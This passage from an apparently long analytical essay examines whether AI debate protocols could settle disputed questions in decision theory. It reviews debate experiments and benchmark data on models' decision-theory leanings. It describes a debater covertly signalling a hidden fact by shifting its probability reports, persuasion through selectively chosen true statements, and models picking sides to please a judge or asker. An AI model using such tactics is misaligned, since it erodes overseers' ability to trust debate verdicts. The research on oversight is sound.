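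Researchers could prove the first claim without making progress on the second. In Newcomb's problem, M would put the disputed comparison to the judges from every angle anyone could think of, but it would still depend on their answers. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out during training and worries about systematic ones. Developers could compare people's judgements with the truth in subjects like mathematics, but people who do well there may not do well where nobody can verify the answer. UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. It also restricts the sketch to questions about AI research and development that don't involve value judgements, so a question about which decision theory to follow may fall outside it.

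Some formal analyses don't need the second claim. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that these analyses represent a task as a computation that occasionally takes a human judgement as input, and treat those judgements as *defining* what is correct.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published one protocol of this kind in 2024, which Holland and colleagues describe. One debater goes through the computation and reports the probability of a particular outcome at each step, including the probability that a human would answer yes to a question. The other can stop at any step and dispute the report. A verifier then samples that step repeatedly, and the first debater loses if its report is too far from the average. The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but with the constants that Holland and colleagues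 give, the verifier would need about 20 million even for the least sensitive computations their theorems cover. If the disputed step is a human judgement, only a simulated human could answer that many times.

In this framework, the correct answer is "yes" if the computation outputs yes more than two thirds of the time, and "no" if it does so less than one third of the time. Suppose the computation asks a randomly chosen philosopher whether to take two boxes, and philosophers answer as they did in the 2020 survey. Leaving aside those who gave other answers, about 56% would say yes, so neither answer would count as correct. If it asked only decision theorists, about 78% would say yes, so "yes" would be correct. If it asked 25 philosophers from the whole profession and output the majority view, it would output yes about 72% of the time, so "yes" would again be correct.

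A verdict therefore counts as correct if it matches the judgments of the people the debate's designer chose to ask, combined in the way the designer chose. This guarantee is still useful because it stops a clever debater from winning with a claim those people would have rejected. But if the designer asked only one-boxers, one-boxing would count as the correct verdict under the same theorem.

### Is there an answer to find?

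Commenting on the forum version of the sketch, Wei Dai questioned whether judges would give good answers. A judge might face a kind of question she has never considered, and she might give a confused answer or need a lot of time and philosophical reasoning to give a good one. A debater might even find an unusual input that works on her the way a "jailbreak" prompt works on a language model.

Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, broadly agreed. He suggested looking for protocols that report uncertainty when questions are too different from those people usually get right. He also suggested formalising part of a subject, so that code and proofs replace some of the human judgements. Dai replied that philosophy is too slow for this, because nobody can quickly become confident that a formalisation is correct. He gave decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data,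 as examples where a proposed solution looked good at first but turned out to be flawed. He knew of no such formalisation that had held up over time.

Irving thought that these two had held up over time, as Newtonian physics has. Newtonian physics is wrong, but it works across a large range of cases, and physicists noticed its limits long before they had a replacement. He thought debaters might similarly be able to show that a question lies beyond the limits of a trusted theory, even if the judge couldn't understand a better one. People would then get no answer to that question but could rely on the answers they did get. Dai objected that nobody can formally describe where the flawed philosophical theories are right, and that an AI limited to Newtonian physics could do disastrously badly against an adversary. Irving accepted that the plan fails if success depends on having the better theory,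 but thought there was a reasonable chance that success wouldn't depend on it.

Decision theory's natural safe region is the set of cases where CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the same act. Debaters could often establish by calculation whether a case belongs to it. But Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and acausal bargaining fall outside it, and declining to answer isn't neutral in these cases. If the foundation does nothing because the debate gave it no answer, it has done what CDT recommends. In a commitment race, waiting for a better theory could also mean losing to someone who didn't wait.

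Irving described decision theory as a field where older theories fail in some games and there is no clear winner among several proposals, such as variants of FDT. Dai thinks the situation is much more confusing. Martín Soto, who had given the team comments on the sketch, strongly disagreed that decision theory is a main reason to expect debate to be hard. He distinguished questions whose true answer takes a lot of computation to find from questions with no true answer, where people can only weigh their intuitions and decide what they want. He put ethics and decision theory in the second group. For example, he thinks the dispute over updateless theories is really about which prior to use, and that choosing a prior requires a kind of moral deliberation. He thinks the first group is a problem for debate, but he expects that problem to appear sooner in technical subjects than in philosophy.

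If Soto is right, a debate about Newcomb's problem can end in the judge's intuition without having failed, because there is nothing else to find. But then how the judge reaches her view matters even more, because no fact could later show that the debaters misled her. Dai worries that human philosophy depends on the path people take, because they accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. He thinks the process is fragile and "probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure". Two AI systems trained to persuade a judge would apply a lot of that pressure.

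Soto has some sympathy with this worry. He agrees that people could waste most of the future's value by choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation, but he considers this separate from the technical problem of making debate work. Researchers who design protocols can sensibly separate the two problems, but the foundation can't, because it has to decide what to do with its budget after hearing the debate.

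### True statements, chosen selectively

A debater can influence a judge without saying anything false. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater could prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests the owners neglected its maintenance. The verdict is correct and every statement is accurate, but the judge also forms a view about who is to blame, which the debaters weren't asked to establish.

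The same could happen in a debate about what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, a question with an agreed answer. An honest debater could illustrate CDT with the seller who takes money from causal decision theorists, or with the baseball bets on which they make money. The judge would correctly conclude from either example that CDT two-boxes, but her opinion of CDT might depend heavily on which one she heard. If she then had to judge which theory is *correct*, the choice of example could determine her verdict.

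Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the protocol in which a debater reports probabilities. The debater knows a secret yes-or-no fact and signals it by shifting all its reports slightly up or down. In the least sensitive computations they cover, a shift of up to about 0.04 percentage points hardly affects its chance of winning. The information the transcript gives about the fact grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until the fact is revealed. With a shift this small, that would take something like millions of rounds. Nobody has tested the effect on human judges, and the proof covers what a transcript reveals, which may differ from what a reader comes to believe. But a debater that argues in ordinary language doesn't need such a subtle signal, because it can choose which true things to mention.

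As a partial remedy, they also propose letting the opponent challenge the *average* error over many rounds. A window of 256 rounds would catch a persistent shift of 0.04 points, but the verifier would have to do more work, and a smaller shift could still go undetected. This remedy seems hard to extend to a debater that favours certain examples. The opponent would have to show that the selection was biased, and people who disagree about decision theory also disagree about which problems make up a fair sample.

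### Checks that a false claim would probably fail

In Zhang and colleagues' model, a single AI defends a claim, and a person checks details of her choice instead of relying on her overall impression. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass. The main condition is that a false claim must have a known chance of failing each check, whatever the AI says. The model also allows for human error. If a false claim would pass a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c, the claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). Multiplying these bounds over successive checks gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim.

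For example, suppose an AI lists what EDT recommends in 400 decision problems, and a user wants to reject any list in which at least a tenth of the answers are wrong. She repeatedly draws a problem at random and works out the answer herself, rejecting the list if any check fails. A list that bad passes each check with probability at most 0.9, so it has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 of them. If she makes a mistake in up to 5% of her checks, she needs 31 passes for the same assurance, and a perfect list's chance of acceptance could be as low as about 20%. If she cuts her error rate to 1%, 29 passes are enough again, and a perfect list has at least about a 75% chance of acceptance.

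Splitting a review into smaller checks can help if each becomes much easier. In an example with assumed error rates, Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices directly with running five quick random tests of the answer. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 6.2% with the direct method and 3.3% with the five tests. In simulations where language models played both roles, the accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models but not others.

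The user can't check in this way whether EDT is *correct*. The model covers only statements with a definite truth value, and on Soto's view the claim that EDT is correct doesn't have one. Even if it does, she would need a check that a false theory fails at a known rate. She could draw a decision problem at random and ask whether EDT gives the rational answer, but she would already have to know that answer.

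## How well do judges do in debate experiments?

Researchers can test whether debate leads a judge to the truth only if they know the truth themselves. Suppose a judge favours two-boxing, reads a debate about Newcomb's problem and switches to one-boxing. An experimenter can record the switch, but can't mark it as an improvement or a mistake. The experimenter could easily mark her answer to a factual question, such as whether astronomers have ever captured an image of a black hole.

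Most debate experiments therefore use questions with known answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, point out that this forces a compromise, because the subjects people hold the strongest opinions on, such as politics, often have no agreed answer. They name one exception, their own earlier experiment, but it used moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions rather than decision theory. Predicting how a judge would handle a debate about EDT thus requires extrapolating from other subjects.

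### Facts the judge doesn't have

Carro and colleagues contrast two results from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't see, and the debates helped weaker judges answer correctly. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues found that when weak AI judges had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judges answer alone.

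For their own experiments, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, a single AI argued for an assigned answer, true or false, and the judge could question the AI. The researchers also had AI judges evaluate the debates.

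| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Individual people improved by 16 points, which is statistically significant, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. A debate that only made them doubt their first answer and guess instead would have raised their accuracy to 50%. With around 90 people in this condition, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They got 58.4% right, which was also not significantly above chance. It is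 therefore unclear whether a judge persuaded by a debate about Newcomb's problem would apply the lesson to the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Confident judges did better. People who read debates gave the correct final answer 61% of the time, compared with 74% for those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An overseer could act only on confident verdicts, but the researchers needed the correct answers to see that confidence went with accuracy. That check isn't available for Newcomb's problem, where there are confident people on both sides.

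Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks, and less when it has to change a belief she already holds. That is discouraging for decision theory. A newcomer might learn a lot from a debate about Newcomb's problem, because she may not have heard the best arguments. Someone who has studied the problem already knows the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and most of the arguments, so the debaters can offer her little except reasons to change her mind.

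The researchers tried to create stubborn judges by instructing AI models to hold a false background belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief got 13.1% of answers right before the debates and 8.1% afterwards. With a true belief, it went from 91.4% to 93.4%. In both cases, the debates on average pushed it further towards what it already thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers also told the judges to change their view if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and warn that some of the results may reflect how each model handled the conflict between the two instructions.

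Discussion among judges could make their verdicts worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the true background belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the false belief adopted the correct answer just 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. A developer who has a panel of identical models discuss a debate about EDT might mainly learn which view the majority started with.

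### Checking an argument or deferring to it

A judge who can see everything relevant to a question can still benefit from having someone point out a mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic that was free to agree or disagree assessed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer, which was defending its own best answer.

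They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
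| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows better than the judge *and* the judge checks what the critic says. They stress that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

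Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Where the critic helped, the verdicts of judges who saw further rounds of argument matched those of judges who didn't 94% to 99% of the time. The charitable foundation whose AI recommended cooperating with distant agents could therefore ask another AI for one critique instead of staging a long debate, and check each objection, such as a cost left out of the sum.

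The result is much less encouraging for the claim that EDT is *correct*. A judge can run a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but has no similar way to test the claim that an agent should hold the contents of the boxes fixed. Researchers also couldn't find out in advance whether the critic knows better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring this before relying on debate, but measuring it requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. They say their experiments don't show whether the benefit extends to subjects where no program can check the answer.

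A judge who can't check an argument may defer to the AI, especially if she already knows its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this with 192 people in *Confirmation bias*. Each person answered four questions on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could consult a language model, which the researchers told them was usually but not always right. It answered three of the four questions correctly. Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

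After consulting the AI, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. Reading both arguments did make people defer less to the AI. On average, these participants multiplied their odds on the AI's answer by about 3 after consulting it, compared with about 5 for the others. These participants were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

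Doing more research didn't stop people from deferring to the AI. In a second study, 106 freelancers read an AI's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes online looking for the right answer. On average, they became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI's answer got 73% right, about the same as everyone else.

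The foundation is in a similar position, because it knows which theory its AI recommended before it hears any debate. It could give the debate to people who haven't seen the recommendation, or at least ask for the best case on each side first. Unlike the foundation, though, the participants knew that the AI was usually right, so deferring to it was a good strategy. Nobody knows how often an AI is right about disputed questions in decision theory, so nobody can say whether a judge should defer to it more or less than she does.

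### Debates without an answer key

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses 300 questions that have no known answers, so neither the judge nor the debaters could look them up. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Fifty came from a collection of contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

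The researchers were interested in an assumption behind debate, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Experimenters with an answer key treat the debater with the false answer as the liar. But a debater who believes a falsehood and defends it isn't lying, and might argue as well as an honest opponent. To test the assumption, the researchers had to find out what the debaters believed.

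The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer. The models had to take a clear stance in no more than 50 words. The researchers then reworded the questions, asked again, and discarded every question on which any model's answer changed, which left 145. In this experiment, a "belief" is a model's most common answer to a question, provided that rewording the question didn't change it. The researchers call the method relatively weak, and a model with no real view still had to pick a side. Applied to decision theory, the method would discard any problem on which a model switched between taking one box and taking two when the wording changed.

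Every pair of models then debated the 145 questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In the main version, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each model argued both sides of every question.

The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of their debates. o3 was rated about +111 and Gemini −88, so o3 should beat Gemini about three times in four. The researchers then split each model into two players, one arguing for its beliefs and one arguing against them, and recalculated the ratings. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their beliefs. The researchers read this as support for the assumption that lies are harder to defend.

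Another explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters from the start. On average, Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of the simultaneous debates about it, regardless of which model defended that side. Carro and colleagues think Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they didn't measure those beliefs. Many of the questions also have a popular answer. One asks whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go, and another whether a student should search the internet during an exam. A model that argues against its beliefs on these questions has to defend bribery or cheating.

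Suppose the judge ignores the debates and always gives its own opinion, which matches the debaters' beliefs on 85% of the questions. Debaters would then win 85% of the time when arguing for their beliefs and 15% when arguing against them, even though the arguments had no effect. Having each model argue both sides keeps one model from getting the easier side more often, but it doesn't remove this problem, because the easier side is usually also the one the models believe. A better experiment would record the judge's opinion beforehand and look at the questions where it differed from the debaters' beliefs.

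Even if sincere debaters are more persuasive, that would not help much with Newcomb's problem. In a debate between Lewis and Yudkowsky, both would have been sincere, so neither would have had the disadvantage of lying. The same would be true of a debate between a model that consistently two-boxes and one that consistently one-boxes. At most, a judge could use the advantage of sincerity to detect what a debater believes, not which theory is correct.

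She might not learn even that if the debaters chose their own sides. In another part of the 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues described to a model a made-up judge who would probably disagree with it, then asked which side it would prefer to defend. For example, if a model put duty first, they told it that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side that such a judge would like, but rarely switched when they had no description. The actual judge was instructed to be objective and did not play the character. So if a model chose to defend two-boxing in front of a known two-boxer, its choice might only reflect the judge's view.

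The researchers also compared the quality of the arguments by giving GPT-5-chat pairs written by the same model about the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though that side won less often.

Carro and colleagues suggest that this could be because lying takes effort and leads to more elaborate stories, as it does in people, but they doubt that this reasoning applies to AI. If the judge was mostly following its own opinion, a simpler explanation is that a debater with the unpopular side has to work harder to make a case, and loses anyway. Either way, scoring a debate about EDT by who won could give a different result from scoring it with a model trained to grade written arguments.

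Researchers can detect some of a judge's faults without an answer key. When the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings of models. Nobody thinks speaking order affects whether it is right to take a bribe, so this must be a bias, whatever the right answers are. Researchers could run the same test on debates about Newcomb's problem.

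But the judge's consistency in the 2025 experiments doesn't show that it was right, and the experiments couldn't measure whether it was. They also couldn't show that the debates changed its verdicts, let alone improved them, because it hadn't given an opinion beforehand. And the experiments used no human judges, who might be more open to argument than Haiku was, or more attached to their views.

### A test closer to decision theory

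Researchers could come closer by using questions that resemble decision theory problems but have provable answers, and hiding those answers from the judge. One good choice would be the question of whether the two DUPOC programs cooperate. They provably do, given a long enough search, but nearly all the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues asked expected them to defect.

In the experiment, a judge would record her guess and her confidence. One AI would then argue that the programs cooperate and another that they defect, and she would decide again. Other judges would spend the same time thinking alone, hearing from only one AI, or reading one AI's answer and a single critique of it. If debate worked, judges who began with the wrong guess would reach the right answer more often in the debate group than in the other groups.

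The experimenters would need many such questions, and the intuitive answer to some of them should be correct. Otherwise, judges could score well by learning to distrust their intuitions. For example, some debates could be about the valid argument that uses a sentence about its own proof, and others about the very similar argument that "proves" Santa Claus exists. Other debates could be about what an unfamiliar decision theory recommends in a newly invented problem. New questions matter most for AI judges, which may have seen published answers in training. Most of the AI judges in the 2026 experiments answered so many questions correctly before the debate that it could not improve their accuracy much.

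The test would need about 170 independent verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 65%.

Even if judges do well in debates about proofs, they may not do well in debates about Newcomb's problem. A judge who concludes that the DUPOC programs defect must have accepted a false step, and the honest debater can try to point it out. In a debate about Newcomb's problem, there may be no false step to find, because the debaters may disagree only about a premise. A judge who is very good at following surprising proofs may not be especially good at choosing between premises.

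The same judges, half of them committed one-boxers and half committed two-boxers, could therefore go on to judge debates about Newcomb's problem. The experimenters would vary who speaks first and which model argues for which side. They couldn't mark the verdicts as right or wrong, but they would have good reason to disregard them if they depended on the speaking order or went to the more skilful model whichever theory it was defending.

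## Is it evidence that more capable models favour one theory?

AI models that know more about decision theory are less likely to side with causal decision theory. But decision theorists are much more likely than philosophers in general to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is the choice causal decision theory recommends. If learning about the subject reliably led to the right answer, it would lead people and models toward the same theory, so at least one of these patterns probably has another cause.

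The finding about models comes from DTBench's 130 unscored attitude questions, which are about the choices a model itself endorses. Epoch AI records how often each model gives the answer that EDT recommends. A question doesn't have to mention either theory. For example, it could be about whether to vote in an election, with voting labelled as the EDT answer because one person's vote is evidence that similar people will vote too.

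DTBench compares these attitudes with models' scores on the capability questions, their scores on TextArena (which isn't specific to decision theory) and their release dates. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Correlation of siding against CDT with | Anthropic models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| DTBench capability score | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TextArena score | 0.95 | 0.44 |
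| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models) | 0.45 |

Across all developers, the correlation between attitudes and DTBench capability is 0.8. Squaring the correlations in the first row shows that capability accounts for about 94% of the variation in attitudes among Anthropic's models, but only about 30% among OpenAI's.

Anthropic reports the same pattern in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5, which describe how it tested each model. Anthropic also used DTBench, so its results confirm the measurement but aren't a separate test of what it means. Among Anthropic's flagship models, attitudes track release date as closely as they track capability, so anything else that changed steadily from one release to the next would fit the data equally well.

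### Against CDT, but for what?

On nearly all the attitude questions, EDT recommends the same answer as FDT and UDT, so the trend is better described as a move away from CDT than towards EDT. When asked directly which theory they prefer, models usually name FDT or UDT over ordinary EDT. The DTBench team would like to add questions that separate the updateless theories from the others, but says this isn't currently a priority.

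Some questions are also confounded, because a model could answer them for reasons unrelated to decision theory. One of DTBench's creators reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7's answers didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen were confounded, like the earlier example about whether an assistant must warn a programmer. These probably make the model look closer to CDT than it is. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the other 17, so a preference for FDT can't explain the model's answers to those 13.

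### Understanding the question

Stronger models may appear to favour EDT more strongly just because they misunderstand fewer questions. Suppose every model gives the EDT answer 80% of the time when it understands a problem, and picks one of two answers at random when it doesn't. A model that understands 20% of the problems will give the EDT answer 56% of the time. One that understands 95% will give it about 79% of the time, even though both have the same leanings.

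Oesterheld and colleagues tested this explanation in their original 2024 study. They grouped questions about the same scenario, some asking what EDT or CDT would recommend and others asking what the model itself would do. Using a regression, they found that a model's overall capability still predicted its attitude after controlling for its capability score on that scenario. If two models do equally well on the factual questions about a scenario, the one that is more capable overall is still more likely to side with EDT.

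This counts against random guessing as the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out as part of it. A few questions can only roughly measure how well a model understands a scenario, and the model's overall score may reflect some of the understanding that those questions miss. The regression also can't show why stronger models have a different view. They might reason better or have been trained on different data.

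A cleaner test would hold the training fixed and change only how well the model reasons. The DTBench team tried this by comparing the attitudes of the same recent models at different levels of reasoning effort. The results were too noisy to show much, because extra effort hardly improved the models' capability scores.

Researchers could also compare models of different sizes from one family, which probably learned from similar text. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* includes one such pair. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model agreed with EDT on 63% of the attitude questions, and the 31-billion-parameter version agreed on 70%. This fits the trend, but with 130 questions each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

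### What the models have read

Much of the discussion of FDT and UDT has taken place on LessWrong, an internet forum. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 of its users, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. If a model's training data on decision theory came largely from the forum, it would include many more people defending one-boxing than if it came from philosophy departments.

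The models' choice of theory gives some support to this explanation. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported asking models which decision theory is correct, without suggesting any candidates. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in 100 out of 100 samples. Fable often added that it liked the forum's theories in general. FDT is much less popular among academic decision theorists, so a model trained only on their journals would probably not have named it so consistently.

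But a supporter of FDT can reply that the models were trained on the journals too, and that the stronger ones favour FDT because its arguments are better. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what each model was trained on and how its developer weighted it. Some people have suggested that Anthropic trains more heavily on LessWrong, but they have offered no data.

If other companies train on text written by Claude, their models may pick up Claude's attitudes. Leaving out Anthropic's models lowers the overall correlation only from 0.80 to 0.78, so those models don't produce the pattern by themselves. But the other models may still not have reached their views separately, because any that had learned from Claude would remain in the data.

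### Rewarding a model for beating its copies

Developers increasingly train several AI agents together, and this might also change the agents' views, in a direction that depends on how they are rewarded. If a whole team shares one score, training favours agents that cooperate. If each agent gets its own score, a standard learning algorithm rewards it for doing better against the other agents' current behaviour, and theory predicts that the agent will end up behaving as CDT recommends.

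The Kimi experiment tested whether this kind of training changes how a model answers abstract questions about decision theory. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 32 short stories with the structure of a twin prisoner's dilemma. In one story, two instances of the model each run a market stall and must either hold their price or slash it. Each gets 1 point if both hold and nothing if both slash. If only one slashes, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. None of the stories used terms such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi still reliably recognised the set-up.

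At each training step, Kimi answered every story 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by the average points it would earn against the other answers to the same story, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose 90% of a large group cooperate. A cooperator averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points, and a defector averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The group's average is 0.9, so training makes defection more common. Defection keeps spreading in this way, even though a group in which everyone defects earns nothing.

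After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, measured over 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from matching only EDT to matching only CDT and two changed the other way, a net loss of about a third of the answers that had matched only EDT. Only three of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor and three were abstract, so the effect extended well beyond the kind of game Kimi had trained on.

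Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, and the researchers found it hard to distinguish the slight drop from noise. Training can therefore change which decision theory a model favours with little effect on its measured ability. This weakens the inference from "better models favour this theory" to "better reasoning leads to this theory".

It is less clear that the games taught Kimi to *reason* as a causal decision theorist, because an EDT agent might have defected too. In these games, an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 if its copy cooperates, so EDT recommends cooperating only if the agent's own cooperation raises the probability of the copy's by more than 50 percentage points. Two instances of a model have the same tendencies, but they can choose differently because each answer is partly random. If Kimi knew that it cooperated exactly 70%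 of the time, it would learn nothing new about its copy from its own choice. If it thought every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, cooperating would raise its estimate of that rate to two thirds, and defecting would lower it to one third. The difference is about 33 percentage points, so EDT would recommend defecting.

Kimi may have learned to defect and then favoured the theory that people most often associate with defecting. If so, its stated view is a by-product of its behaviour, and there is even less reason to treat that view as expert testimony.

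The researchers used simple games and made the effect easy to produce. They don't expect companies to train models directly on twin prisoner's dilemmas, and they have no good estimate of how strong the effect would be in ordinary training. Developers might also be able to override it easily. For now, the trend among released models is in the opposite direction. One of DTBench's developers takes this as a sign that AI companies aren't yet doing much multi-agent training of the relevant kind. Shared rewards could also be pushing models away from CDT. Researchers could test this by giving Kimi the same stories, rewarding each pair for its combined score, and seeing whether its stated views moved towards FDT.

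### Side effects of unrelated training

Training can change a model's answers even when it doesn't involve copies or predictors. In September 2026, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reported training four models to be cautious with their own money and computing power. For each model, the researchers wrote a description of a risk-averse character and gave it to a copy of the model. They then trained the original to respond as the copy did, but without the description. They repeated this with twelve versions of the description.

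They also trained each model on comparison characters, including one who loved risk and one who had nothing to do with risk and was devoted to the fluorite collection in a small town's mineral hall. The table shows each version's agreement with EDT on the attitude questions.

| Model | Before training | Risk-averse, average of 12 | Risk-seeking | Fluorite enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 53% | 47% | 59% |
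| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 59% | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74% | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70% | 69% | 71% | 73% |

On average, risk-averse training reduced agreement with EDT in all four models, though by less than a point in the largest. Agreement with CDT rose by between 4 and 7 points in the other three. The researchers think a small move towards CDT suits a risk-averse agent. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about what its many copies will choose may see itself as choosing for all of them. The total outcome of many independent gambles is fairly predictable, so each gamble would seem less risky to such an agent.

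The comparison characters make that explanation doubtful. Risk-*seeking* training reduced Qwen3.5-9B's agreement with EDT even further, from 63% to 47%. Qwen3.8-27B's agreement fell about as much when it was trained to love fluorite as when it was trained to avoid risk. Each comparison is a single training run, so some of these differences may be noise. Still, the results suggest that training a model on something else can unintentionally shift its attitude to decision theory. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 points throughout, and Kimi's capability score had also stayed nearly constant.

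### Asking in a different way

A model's stated theory can also change with the prompt. In the test above, Fable 5 always named FDT, which recommends one-boxing. But in an informal test that a forum commenter described, Fable two-boxed under the default prompt and one-boxed only when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position.

Fable may have taken the default question to be about what experts think, and so could have answered "two-box" while personally favouring FDT. Or it may adjust its view to whatever it thinks the person asking wants. Someone who asks a chatbot about decision theory is quite likely to have met FDT on the forum and to like it. Some people suspect that Claude similarly predicts which answer Anthropic would prefer. The commenter's prompt mentioned philosophers, not Anthropic, so it didn't test that suspicion directly, but it showed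 that Fable gives some weight to other people's opinions.

After training, Kimi's judgement of cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma changed when the question mentioned *LessWrong*. The Kimi researchers asked it whether cooperating in that dilemma is irrational. It never said yes before training, but did in 18 of 20 samples afterwards. When they asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no every time, before and after training. The forum's users mostly favour cooperating, so the trained model contradicted itself across conversations. Its written reasoning suggests that mentioning the forum led it to find reasons to agree with the forum's users.

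Models may also give a familiar answer without following any theory. In an informal test in early 2026, seven models all one-boxed in Newcomb's problem. The tester then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could contain only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, a one-boxer would then average about $991 and a two-boxer about $1,010, so CDT, EDT and FDT would all recommend taking both boxes. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two-boxing. Grok 4 calculated roughly the same averages as DeepSeek but still took one box.

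The tester asked each model only once or twice, and the question didn't specify the predictor's accuracy. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing would still pay a dollar more, so another model's choice not to switch could have been justified. But Grok's answer doesn't follow from its own calculation under any of the three theories. It looks more like a habit of one-boxing, which a model could easily pick up from text in which clever people one-box. On DTBench, this habit would usually count as agreement with EDT.

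### How many witnesses?

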